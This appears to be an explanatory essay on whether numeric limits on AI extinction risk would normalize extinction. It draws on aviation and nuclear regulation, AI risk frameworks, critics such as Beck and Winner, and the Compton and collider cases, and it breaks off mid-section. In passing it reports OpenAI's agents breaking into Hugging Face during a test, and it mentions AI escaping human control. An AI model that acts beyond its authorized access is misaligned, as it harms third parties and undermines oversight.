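# Do Numeric Risk Limits Normalize Human Extinction? The Objection and the Replies

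## What is a numeric limit on extinction risk?

A numeric limit on extinction risk is a published figure for the highest probability of human extinction that a company, regulator or government will accept from an activity, in this case the development of artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide whether to train and release each new model, and some researchers think those decisions carry a real chance of killing everyone. Aviation and nuclear regulators already publish such figures for accidents, and several risk management specialists want AI developers or their regulators to do the same for extinction. Critics reply that a published number would make extinction look like one more business risk.

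### Estimates, limits and capability thresholds

A *risk estimate* is a judgment of how likely a harm is. A *risk tolerance*, or numeric limit, is how likely a harm may be before an activity must stop or change. The two are easy to confuse because both can be percentages for the same event.

A researcher who says "I think the chance is 10%" that AI causes human extinction is giving an estimate. (People in the field call a personal estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster a *p(doom)*.) New evidence could raise or lower the estimate, and it doesn't commit the researcher to any policy, so someone who holds it could still want all frontier development banned tomorrow. If a company's board announces, "We accept up to 10%," it is setting a rule, which the company may keep or break but which no discovery about AI could show to be false.

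A decision requires both an estimate of the risk and a limit on it. A company that estimates the risk at 10% may go ahead if its limit is 10%, but if its limit is one in a million, it must stop or find safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of 100,000. An optimist and a pessimist could accept the same limit and still disagree about whether a particular model exceeds it.

A company can also take a risk without naming a figure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies necessarily accept some level of risk when they decide to start a large training run or release a model. They give the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. An *implicit tolerance* is the level of risk a company accepts in such a decision when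 nobody has stated a limit.

Most frontier developers instead use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company judged its model Astra to have reached the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. Reaching this level obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. The definition describes what the model can do but doesn't specify how likely anyone is to be hurt.

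### Working limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known limit in engineering is one in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts equipment failures on large airplanes by how bad their effects would be and sets a maximum frequency for each class. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a "major" failure, which might distress or injure passengers or add seriously to the pilots' workload, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight-hours. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of people, should occur no more than about once in 10 million. A "catastrophic" failure, which means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane, should occur on the order of once in a billion flight-hours or less.

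The number is only one part of the FAA's safety assessment. It limits the probability of each catastrophic failure condition separately, not the overall probability that the airplane crashes. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA treats a calculated probability below the limit as some evidence of a safe design, but not necessarily enough. When the agency began attaching probabilities to failures in 1982, it meant them to supplement engineering judgment.

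Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two thresholds for any one person's risk of dying from an accident at a nuclear site. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), ONR regards a risk above one in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million per year as "broadly acceptable". Risks in between are "tolerable", which British regulators distinguish from "acceptable". Even below one in 10,000, operators have a legal duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the thresholds are stricter, at one in 100,000 and one in 10 million per year.

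ONR is now rewording the scheme while keeping these figures. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed replacing "numerical targets" with "risk indicators". The lower number in each pair marks the point below which inspectors should stop pressing for improvements, and the draft itself, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), warns them against reading it as a target or objective. An old plant that exceeds the upper number may keep running for a time if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk. ONR (2026) aims to publish the final text in December 2026.

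ONR makes an exception for security threats, where it uses qualitative judgment instead of these numbers. It reasons that an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately, which makes the threat unsuited to numerical estimation. This exception probably matters for applying nuclear practice to AI, because many of the feared scenarios involve malicious people or AI systems that work around their controls.

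All of these limits concern bounded harms. A crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. ONR's worst category, "100 or more" deaths, has no stated upper limit, but the accident starts at one site and the rest of the country can respond. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible or global harm would remove the chance to do so.

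### What one in a million would mean for extinction

Suppose, then, that a government borrowed the lower British figure and set the limit for human extinction at one in a million per year. About 8.2 billion people are alive. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die:

0.000001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200 deaths per year.

Small yearly risks also add up. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of extinction at some point in a century is

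1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000.

Under this limit, each of us would face a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death from this source, right at the edge of what ONR calls broadly acceptable. That is an ordinary risk for one person, but in this case everybody would die together. ONR's lower figure for an accident that kills 100 people is one in 10 million, so the imagined limit would allow extinction to be ten times as probable as that. To keep expected deaths at the level implied by ONR's figure, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be about one in 820 trillion, which is far too small for anyone to hope to check.

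The figure of 8,200 deaths a year is an average; in any given year, human extinction would kill either everyone or no one. The figure also counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so anyone who gives those people moral weight will think the figure understates the loss. Ethicists have long disagreed about how much it does so.

Extinction would also leave nobody to respond to it. After an airliner crashes, relatives grieve and receive compensation, investigators recover the wreckage, and the regulator can lower the limit if it was too high. A good record before extinction wouldn't offer much reassurance either. Even if the true risk were one in 1,000 per year, a thousand times the limit, humanity would still have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, so people could far exceed the limit for generations without noticing anything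 wrong.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, made the early case for numeric limits in frontier AI. Their limits cover specific harms. For instance, a company might decide that its system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues like such limits because they directly address harm, which is what people care about. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, so a company will often be unable to tell whether it is within its limit.

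Koessler and colleagues propose using the limit mostly indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is too much. It then builds a risk model, a map of the pathways from an AI system to the harm, and uses it to work out at what level of ability the risk would pass the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company then tests for the ability, which is much easier than measuring the risk. Koessler and colleagues want the numeric limit to inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve.

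Koessler and colleagues list arguments for and against limits, two of which conflict directly. A limit fixed in advance may prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, since a company with an expensive new model and no prior limit can always decide that the model's risk is acceptable. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. That may be one reason to involve someone other than the company, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define the limits.

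In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want risk management to start from a risk tolerance. They work mainly at SaferAI, which evaluates how AI companies manage risk. In the long run, they would express the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a numerical probability for a scenario described in words. Their example is a ceiling of 10% per year on the chance that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

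How strict a limit is depends on its unit of time. A limit of 10% per year allows up to about a 65% chance of extinction over a decade. Limits from different industries also need a common unit before they can be compared. Campos and colleagues convert aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight-hours to one per 114,155 plane-years. For an airplane that flies continuously, that is nearly nine times looser than a limit of one in a million per year, though the per-hour figure looks a thousand times stricter.

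The choice between the two forms of limit matters for extinction. Multiplying probability by severity makes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equivalent to the certain deaths of 8,200 people, and anyone who cares about future generations or the absence of survivors will reject that equivalence. A limit on a described scenario, such as "no more than such-and-such a chance per year that humanity dies out", avoids this problem because it doesn't assign a number to how bad extinction would be, although somebody still has to choose the maximum probability.

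Campos and colleagues then translate the tolerance into measurements of danger, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and of protection, such as how often a containment measure works. The tolerance and the danger level together determine how much protection a company needs. They suggest, for example, asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised by 10 percentage points a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company. If the company developing the model cannot reach the required level of protection, it must pause development.

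Campos and colleagues also think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as the FAA does for aircraft. They argue that without such regulation, developers still set a tolerance through their choice of safeguards, but most outsiders cannot tell what it is. In the meantime, they would rather have developers write the number down after consulting the public.

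### What companies publish now

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, and they mostly chose capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes capability thresholds as a limited proxy for risk, because they mainly capture whether a harm is possible. The thresholds often leave out circumstances that also affect the level of risk, such as who is trying to attack what.

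When the companies do discuss risk directly, they tend to describe it with adjectives. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". This wording doesn't specify how small the risks must be. It may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. In that breach, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

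In the fullest survey of such documents, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The rest scored below 10%. None of the twelve expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them.

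Several companies had supplied half of a limit: a severity of harm, without an acceptable probability. For OpenAI, a harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI named more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Even less was specified for the risk closest to extinction, AI systems escaping human control. xAI set no tolerance level for it, and Google DeepMind expressly declined to attach risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

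No company scored above 34% overall, and the median was 18%. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers, so a low score partly measures how far a company is from SaferAI's own idea of good practice. The graders also assessed what the companies promise in their documents, which may differ from what they do. But the absence of any stated probability does not depend on how the criteria are weighted.

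In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that even the fuller frameworks companies had recently published sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds. It advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones" and to reverse the retreat on pausing in its revised scaling policy. It advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and grade them by risk.

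A measurable threshold need not be a limit on risk, though. OpenAI already had a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An outsider could in principle check this threshold, but it measures the speed of progress. A company could set many such thresholds without stating what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

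A company that stated a limit would also have a duty to show that it was staying below it. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators do this with long, structured arguments from evidence, which the nuclear industry calls safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such documents an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

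## What does the objection claim, and where does it come from?

Critics who say that a published limit would "normalize" extinction, by making it look like one more business risk, usually make the point in a sentence or two. At full length, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A company or government that publishes a limit above zero declares some probability of human extinction acceptable.
2. This declaration communicates approval of the risk, or gives developers permission to run it, or supplies a figure that somebody will later raise.
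3. Each of these is a serious wrong in itself or makes extinction more likely.
4. The good that a published limit does is not enough to make up for this.
5. Companies and governments should therefore not publish one.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. A developer might try to avoid it by calling the risk "tolerable" rather than "acceptable", a distinction British nuclear regulators make, though many listeners would probably miss the difference. A limit of exactly zero would avoid the premise, but nobody can prove that a frontier model has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so such a limit would amount to a ban.

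The fourth premise is that normalizing extinction does more harm than the limit prevents. Critics rarely state this premise, but the argument fails without it. If a published limit made the public slightly more relaxed about extinction but also stopped one reckless training run, many people who dislike numeric limits would still think that a good trade.

### Three versions

The second premise joins three different claims with "or", and a critic can hold any one of them without the others.

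The *expressive version* holds that declaring a limit is wrong because of what the declaration communicates. On this view, a company that announces it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has already wronged the people whose lives it is talking about, even if it goes bankrupt the next day and never builds anything. This version is right only if a limit communicates approval of the risks below it as well as refusal of the risks above it, the company can't cancel that approval with a disclaimer, and the wrong is grave enough to outweigh any lives the limit might save. Evidence that people ordinarily understand safety limits as promises to stop would count against it. It would be odd, for example, to accuse aviation regulators of approving of crashes because their limits are above zero.

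The *permission version* is a prediction about what developers, lawmakers and the public will do. For it to be true, at least some projects that would otherwise have met resistance must go ahead because their developers can point to a published limit and say they are under it. The prediction is false if developers would have gone ahead anyway, as they do now with no number to cite, or if the limit stops more projects than it helps go ahead. A critic can't establish it just by finding a company that boasts about compliance, because without the limit the company might have boasted about something else.

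According to the *drift version*, the first number matters less than the later ones. A board might set its limit at one in a million. When a promising model's estimated risk is two in a million, the directors, who by now regard one in a million as normal, decide that two is hardly different and raise the limit. Ten such doublings would bring it to about one in a thousand, which nobody would have proposed at the start.

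Anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to move toward a number seen beforehand, could be only part of the explanation, because a strict limit should make people less tolerant of risk. Someone who would have accepted a 1% risk should accept less after seeing a limit of one in a million. For the drift version of the objection to hold, some pressure, such as the money already spent on a model, must also raise limits more often than it lowers them. The limit must also end up looser than the implicit tolerance the company would have reached without publishing anything. A record of safety limits that mostly tightened over time would be strong evidence against the drift version.

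One of these claims can be true of a limit when the others are not. If a company adopts a limit in secret, the public learns nothing from it and the company cannot cite it in its defense, but the directors could still get used to it and raise it.

### Why better measurement would not answer it

Suppose an instrument can measure, without error, the probability that an AI model will cause human extinction, and every company reports its readings honestly. A company with a limit of one in a million tests its new model and gets a reading of one in two million.

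The instrument removes the most familiar complaint about such numbers. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks whether anyone can justify the specific estimates cited in the policy debate. It argues that when a liberal government restricts what people may do, it shouldn't rely on disputed beliefs that a reasonable person is free to reject, but nobody could reasonably reject a reading from the instrument. The instrument also removes the worry that companies would produce artificially low estimates.

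None of this helps with normalization. The company has still announced that it finds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone acceptable. It can cite the limit when asked why it released the model, and its directors can raise the limit next year.

Perfect measurement might even strengthen two versions of the objection. A risk estimate that everyone trusts would more easily justify taking the risk than one that half the experts dispute. And a company that wants to release a model above its limit can currently either understate the risk or raise the limit. With perfect measurement, it could only raise the limit, though everyone would see it do so, which is harder to ensure when the estimate is guesswork.

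Someone can also complain that the estimates are unreliable without making the other complaint. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main weakness of numeric limits, but they still want companies to start experimenting with such limits.

### Nuclear war and the discussion of mass death

The objection is older than the worry about AI. In 1960 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published *On Thermonuclear War*, which discussed how such a war might start, how to make one less likely, and how a country might fight and survive it. James Newman, reviewing the book for *Scientific American* in 1961, wondered whether Kahn really existed and called it "a moral tract on mass murder" that taught readers how to plan it, get away with it and justify it (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, 2005).

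Newman objected to more than factual error. He thought that writing about the deaths of millions in the tone of a planning document was already taking part in justifying them. His charge is close to the expressive version of the objection, but it is also partly the permission version, since people who have learned how to justify something may be more willing to do it.

Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, an extract from his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, answered critics who held that nobody should have written such a book. He argued that the trade in girls for brothels in Victorian England lasted for years after other countries had largely ended it, partly because respectable people could not mention it and so could not organize against it. He also compared his critics to kings who punished messengers for bad news and were badly informed as a result, though the news itself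 did not change.

Kahn answered the charge that cold analysis breeds callousness by saying that we do not flash pictures of a patient's wife and children at a surgeon during an operation. We want the surgeon to know that the patient matters and then to concentrate. He also opposed keeping the analysis secret, because the public in a democracy directly or indirectly decides policy and should do so with more information rather than less. He was less dogmatic than his reputation suggests, and allowed that people may avoid some evils by not talking about them. He wrote of those who favored secrecy, "I do not know for sure, but I think they are wrong."

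This is a good answer to anyone who wants silence about the danger. About five years after Kahn's first book, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books likened him to Dr. Strangelove, the mad adviser in Stanley Kubrick's film. But the reviewer suggested that he horrified people because he made them look at what their own political failures had created.

This defense is weaker against someone who objects to a limit. Most of the questions that Kahn defended call for estimates, such as how likely an accidental war is or what would remain after an attack on fifty cities. A critic of numeric limits can welcome all of those. But Kahn's list also includes the question of whether it could be all right to risk half a billion or a billion people but not three billion, which was roughly everyone alive at the time. That question is about tolerance, and he didn't answer it there. A person who publishes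 a limit does answer it, and the comparison with a surgeon doesn't help defend that answer, because a surgeon's patient has normally agreed to the operation.

### Pollution and acceptable harm

The fullest statement of the objection comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992), in *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986. Beck attacked a German decree that set "acceptable levels" of pesticides and other chemicals in food by listing the maximum permitted amount of each substance. "Whoever limits pollution has also concurred in it", he wrote. He thought the obvious rule was that people should not poison one another, and that the decree replaced it with a rule that they should not poison one another completely, then specified how much poisoning was allowed.

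Beck argued that people then overlook the permitted dose. A manufacturer who stays within the levels has officially poisoned nobody, however much toxin the food contains. The public receives what he called a permanent ration of poisoning, and people stop asking whether anyone should be poisoning food at all. He also called the levels "blank checks" and a symbolic tranquilizer that reassures a worried public that somebody is paying attention.

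Several of his other complaints are about measurement or design, and better science could in principle resolve them. Regulators infer safe human doses from animals, yet guinea pigs are thousands of times more sensitive than hamsters to TCDD, the dioxin released in the 1976 accident at Seveso, Italy. Regulators also set each level separately, although people take in many toxins at once. Beck compared this to a gang of poisoners who each tell the judge that their own dose was below the limit. The same problem could arise with extinction risk. If ten companies each kept to a separate yearly limit of one in a million, the total could reach about one in 100,000. A regulator could fix that by setting a single limit for all of them together, but this would not answer the charge of concurring in the harm.

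The obvious reply is that limits also prohibit. A decree that permits a small amount of a pesticide forbids every larger amount, which farmers could otherwise use freely. Beck conceded that the limits may prevent the very worst. He perhaps conceded more than he intended when he complained that substances missing from the decree's list can circulate without restraint. He considered these omissions more dangerous than anything the decree contained. If leaving a chemical off the list is dangerous, then listing it must restrict its use.

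Beck would answer that his alternative was no poisoning at all, not an empty list, and he resented that officials dismissed this as utopian. So the disagreement is about what would happen without the limit. The decree permits some poisoning compared with a world where nobody adds toxins to food, but forbids some compared with a world where everybody does. Similarly, a person who believes that governments could stop the development of dangerous AI systems altogether would see a limit of one in a million as a concession, while a person who expects companies to build them regardless would see it as a restraint.

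The American political theorist Langdon Winner shifted the argument from limits to the vocabulary of risk in *The Whale and the Reactor*. He was writing after risk assessment had spread through American environmental policy in the 1970s. His chapter "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby" takes its title from a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets more firmly stuck with each blow. He thought environmental and consumer groups were getting stuck in much the same way by arguing about risk.

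Winner argues that the trouble lies in the ordinary meaning of "risk". People try to avoid or remove a hazard, but they sometimes decide to take a risk, because a risk normally comes with a chance of gain. If children walk to school past a deep open pit, reasonable people fill it or fence it. Once they start to assess the "risk" from the pit, they have to estimate the probability of an accident and the cost of a fence, and compare the pit with the other dangers of childhood, all of which delays the fence. Mobil Oil used this kind of comparison in an advertisement, which pointed out that lawn mowers, bathtubs and stairs cause accidents too, and that people accept them for their benefits.

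So critics who agree to talk about risk have tacitly accepted that the activity does some good and that they share in the benefit. Winner compared them to a newcomer at a Las Vegas poker table where the deck is stacked, and added that it is no comfort that nobody stacked it on purpose. He also came close to the drift version of the objection when he observed that industrial practices accepted in the past had become the standard for what would be acceptable in the future.

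Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* (1991) gives the best general reply to this kind of criticism, though she was answering other philosophers. She agreed that the quantitative methods have serious flaws, but argued that every method of making public decisions leaves something out, so a critic has to show that some other method leaves out less. She argued that anyone can inspect and dispute an agency's assumptions when it calculates openly, but if it relies on wisdom and discussion alone, favors, payoffs and ignorance can shape the result and are harder to detect.

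Shrader-Frechette also denied that the calculations force anyone to put a finite value on everything, since an analyst could assign minus infinity to an outcome that violates a basic right. This is of limited help with extinction, because minus infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still minus infinity. A project with a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity would therefore come out exactly as bad as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Choosing between them requires a rule that accounts for the size of the probability.

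In the cases Winner cared about most, such as acid rain and toxic waste, the damage was already happening, so activists could describe it and demand an end to it instead of talking about risk. But he accepted that "risk" was the right word for very uncertain dangers, such as a possible accident with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Extinction from AI is much more like the DNA accident than acid rain, because it hasn't happened and nobody knows whether it will.

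Even there, Winner feared that the word would be used too broadly. He could imagine a rule under which any new genetic configuration would be approved quickly unless somebody showed that it carried a substantial, quantifiable risk. Nobody would ask whether people should take control of human evolution. I think this part of his argument applies best to AI, because a numeric limit on extinction does not address whether anyone should build machines more capable than people.

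Mary O'Brien, a botanist who had spent years campaigning against pesticides, wrote in *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies* (1993) that the whole point of risk assessment is to determine how much damage people may do, when they should be asking how little they could do. Her example was a mill that used chlorine to make cardboard white. Assessors would ask whether fish could still reproduce at the end of the nine-mile stretch of river where the mill's waste mixed with the water, but not whether cardboard needs to be that white.

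O'Brien called her own method alternatives assessment. According to Blackwell's synopsis of her later book, *Making Better Environmental Decisions*, the method starts from the premise that damage to health or the environment is unacceptable if reasonable alternatives exist. A developer who applied it to AI would have to compare a risky model with safer ways of getting the same benefits, such as a narrower system or a slower schedule, before anyone discussed what probability of extinction to allow.

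Her method meets Shrader-Frechette's demand for a rival, but it does not remove the need for a limit. To compare alternatives, people still have to estimate how dangerous each one is and decide which ones are "reasonable". The least harmful option may also be far too dangerous. If every available way of building a system carried a 5% chance of extinction, a ranking would still pick the best one, while a limit could rule them all out. Regulators can also combine the two approaches, as Britain's nuclear regulator does when it expects operators to keep reducing risks that are already within its limits.

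O'Brien also asked whether it was premeditated murder to issue a permit on the estimate that one in 100,000 people would get cancer. The accusation has some force for pollution, because there will almost certainly be victims. If a million people each face that risk independently, about ten of them will get cancer, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000. If the risk is instead a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, almost certainly nobody dies, but there is a small chance that everyone does. Anyone who applies the language of poisoning to extinction risk has to explain why accepting a small chance of an enormous harm is like accepting a near-certain smaller one.

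### Who makes the objection about AI?

Specialists in AI risk management have mostly focused on other objections. Koessler and colleagues discuss four arguments against numeric limits: the difficulty of estimating risk; the incentive to report low numbers; the difficulty of value judgments, such as how much weight to give future generations; and the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose uses its developers can neither foresee nor be expected to police. Normalization is not among them, but Koessler and colleagues present the four as the most important objections rather than a complete list, so they may have known of it and thought it minor.

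The argument about value judgments comes closest to this objection. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make such judgments implicitly, and that the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early. That reply should persuade people who find the judgment hard, but not those who think a company shouldn't make it at all, unless they also accept that leaving the limit unstated normalizes the risk just as much.

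Suspicion of industry's vocabulary is more common among commentators. Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, wrote *Figuring on Biggering* during the week of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, when the British government was promoting "responsible capability scaling", under which companies add safeguards as their models grow more capable. His argument is recognizably Winner's. He warned that governments can't simply import the companies' framing of an issue into policy. He thought that the people building AI might be the worst placed to assess its risks, and that growth creates social problems that no test of a model will reveal.

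But Stilgoe did not discuss numeric tolerances, and he described the more dramatic dangers as "imaginary risks from magical technologies". He complained that talk of them draws attention away from surveillance, labor rights and other present problems. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is imaginary has little reason to fear that a numeric limit will make people too comfortable with it.

An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *how reasonable is taking extinction risk*, comes closer to the drift version. It argues that readers who would let AI companies continue have shown they are open to arguments for risking extinction in return for some benefit, and that somebody may persuade them "time and time again" in the future. The warning is about being willing to take the risk at all, so it applies to people who have never seen a published limit.

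Explicit arguments that numeric risk limits for AI normalize extinction are hard to find, including from 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence about how many people hold the view, because critics have had no number from a frontier developer to denounce, and people may raise the objection in meetings and conversations long before anyone writes it up. The people most alarmed about extinction also have a reason to hesitate before objecting, because a campaigner who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could use a published limit of one in a million to demand that development stop.

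## Has anyone set a numeric limit on a risk to all of humanity?

No frontier developer has published a limit on extinction risk, so the nearest evidence comes from older projects that some people feared could cause global harm. The best-known number comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly let the atomic bomb project continue because the estimated chance of destroying the Earth was just under three in a million. The other two cases are particle colliders, whose builders published upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe, and missions to bring rock back from Mars.

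### The first atomic bomb

At a 1942 meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, on how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to continue, the whole atmosphere might burn. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train east to warn Compton, his superior. According to Compton's memoir, as reported in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men agreed that further experiments were needed.

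The three-in-a-million figure first appeared in 1959, 14 years after the Trinity test exploded the first atomic bomb. The novelist Pearl Buck had interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above "approximately three in one million". She added that the figures came out slightly lower and the project continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the key paragraph.

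If this is accurate, Compton had both a limit and an estimate, and he based his decision on the estimate. But the evidence for it is very weak. The number appears only in Buck's paraphrase. Elsewhere she quotes Compton directly, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", which suggests he would have accepted no chance at all. In Nautilus, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview really took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir nearly word for word. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, also gives a different figure, one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Buck's.

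It is also hard to see what calculation could have produced the figure. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the physics in a classified Los Alamos report in 1946, the year after the test. They compared how fast reacting nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it, mainly as X-rays that escape through the transparent atmosphere. Where they lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered, so the reaction would die out.

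They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". A safety factor of two means that the air loses energy twice as fast as it gains it. This is not a probability, and to get one they would have needed to estimate how likely they were to be wrong about the physics, which they didn't do. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds "nothing resembling a catastrophe risk estimate" in the report, nor any results from which to derive one.

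Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied for decades that there had ever been such a probability. In 1975 a radiation physicist named Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations and so was still worried about ignition when he gave the interview. In 2000 Bethe suggested to Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

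Bethe had been less definite at first. He told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time, and his *Bulletin* article called the public's concern "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946). Wiescher and Langanke note that in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not yet rule ignition out. Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured this in the 1950s and found fusion less likely than Teller's group had assumed. A careful physicist in 1945 could therefore have believed there was some small chance of disaster without having calculated that chance or compared it with a limit.

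Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did say what Buck reported, because the article made Compton look like someone who had gambled with the future of humanity and, as far as Kent knows, he never corrected it. The inference is fair, though Compton died only three years later. Even if it is right, it shows only what Compton told an interviewer long after the war. None of these accounts cites a wartime document containing the limit, or a colleague who remembered hearing it. There is no good evidence that anyone set a numeric limit before the Trinity test.

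If Compton did have a limit in mind, he kept it private, so the public could not get used to it and nobody could cite it to justify the test. Bomb designers later moved from Trinity's 20 kilotons to 20 megatons, a thousand times as much, which reduced the estimated safety margin. Wiescher and Langanke describe physicists who kept worrying about ignition and built an accelerator partly to settle the question, so the move to larger bombs was not clearly a case of drift. Nobody in their account mentions a limit, let alone increases one.

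Once public, the number had an effect that critics of numeric limits would not predict. Kent found no sign of controversy in 1959. But Dudley cited the figure in a warning in 1975, and the Department of Energy then asked Lawrence Livermore Laboratory to reassess the danger. According to Inside Science, the laboratory's director answered that ignition was "completely impossible".

### Particle colliders

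In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his reply seems to have started a different fear, about *strangelets*.

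A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary atoms. To destroy the Earth, strangelets would have to exist, last long enough, carry a negative charge, form in the collider and survive being slowed by the surrounding matter. They would then have to absorb ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists had strong theoretical arguments against the early steps. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the panel that Brookhaven commissioned concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe.

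The panel also offered a check that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If those collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone. Its survival sets an upper bound on how often this can happen, and physicists can scale that bound to the number of collisions in RHIC's planned ten-year run. The panel's final figures imply an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe of between two in 100 billion and one in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. A second team's paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the rate at which stars explode to get a main bound of two in 100 million.

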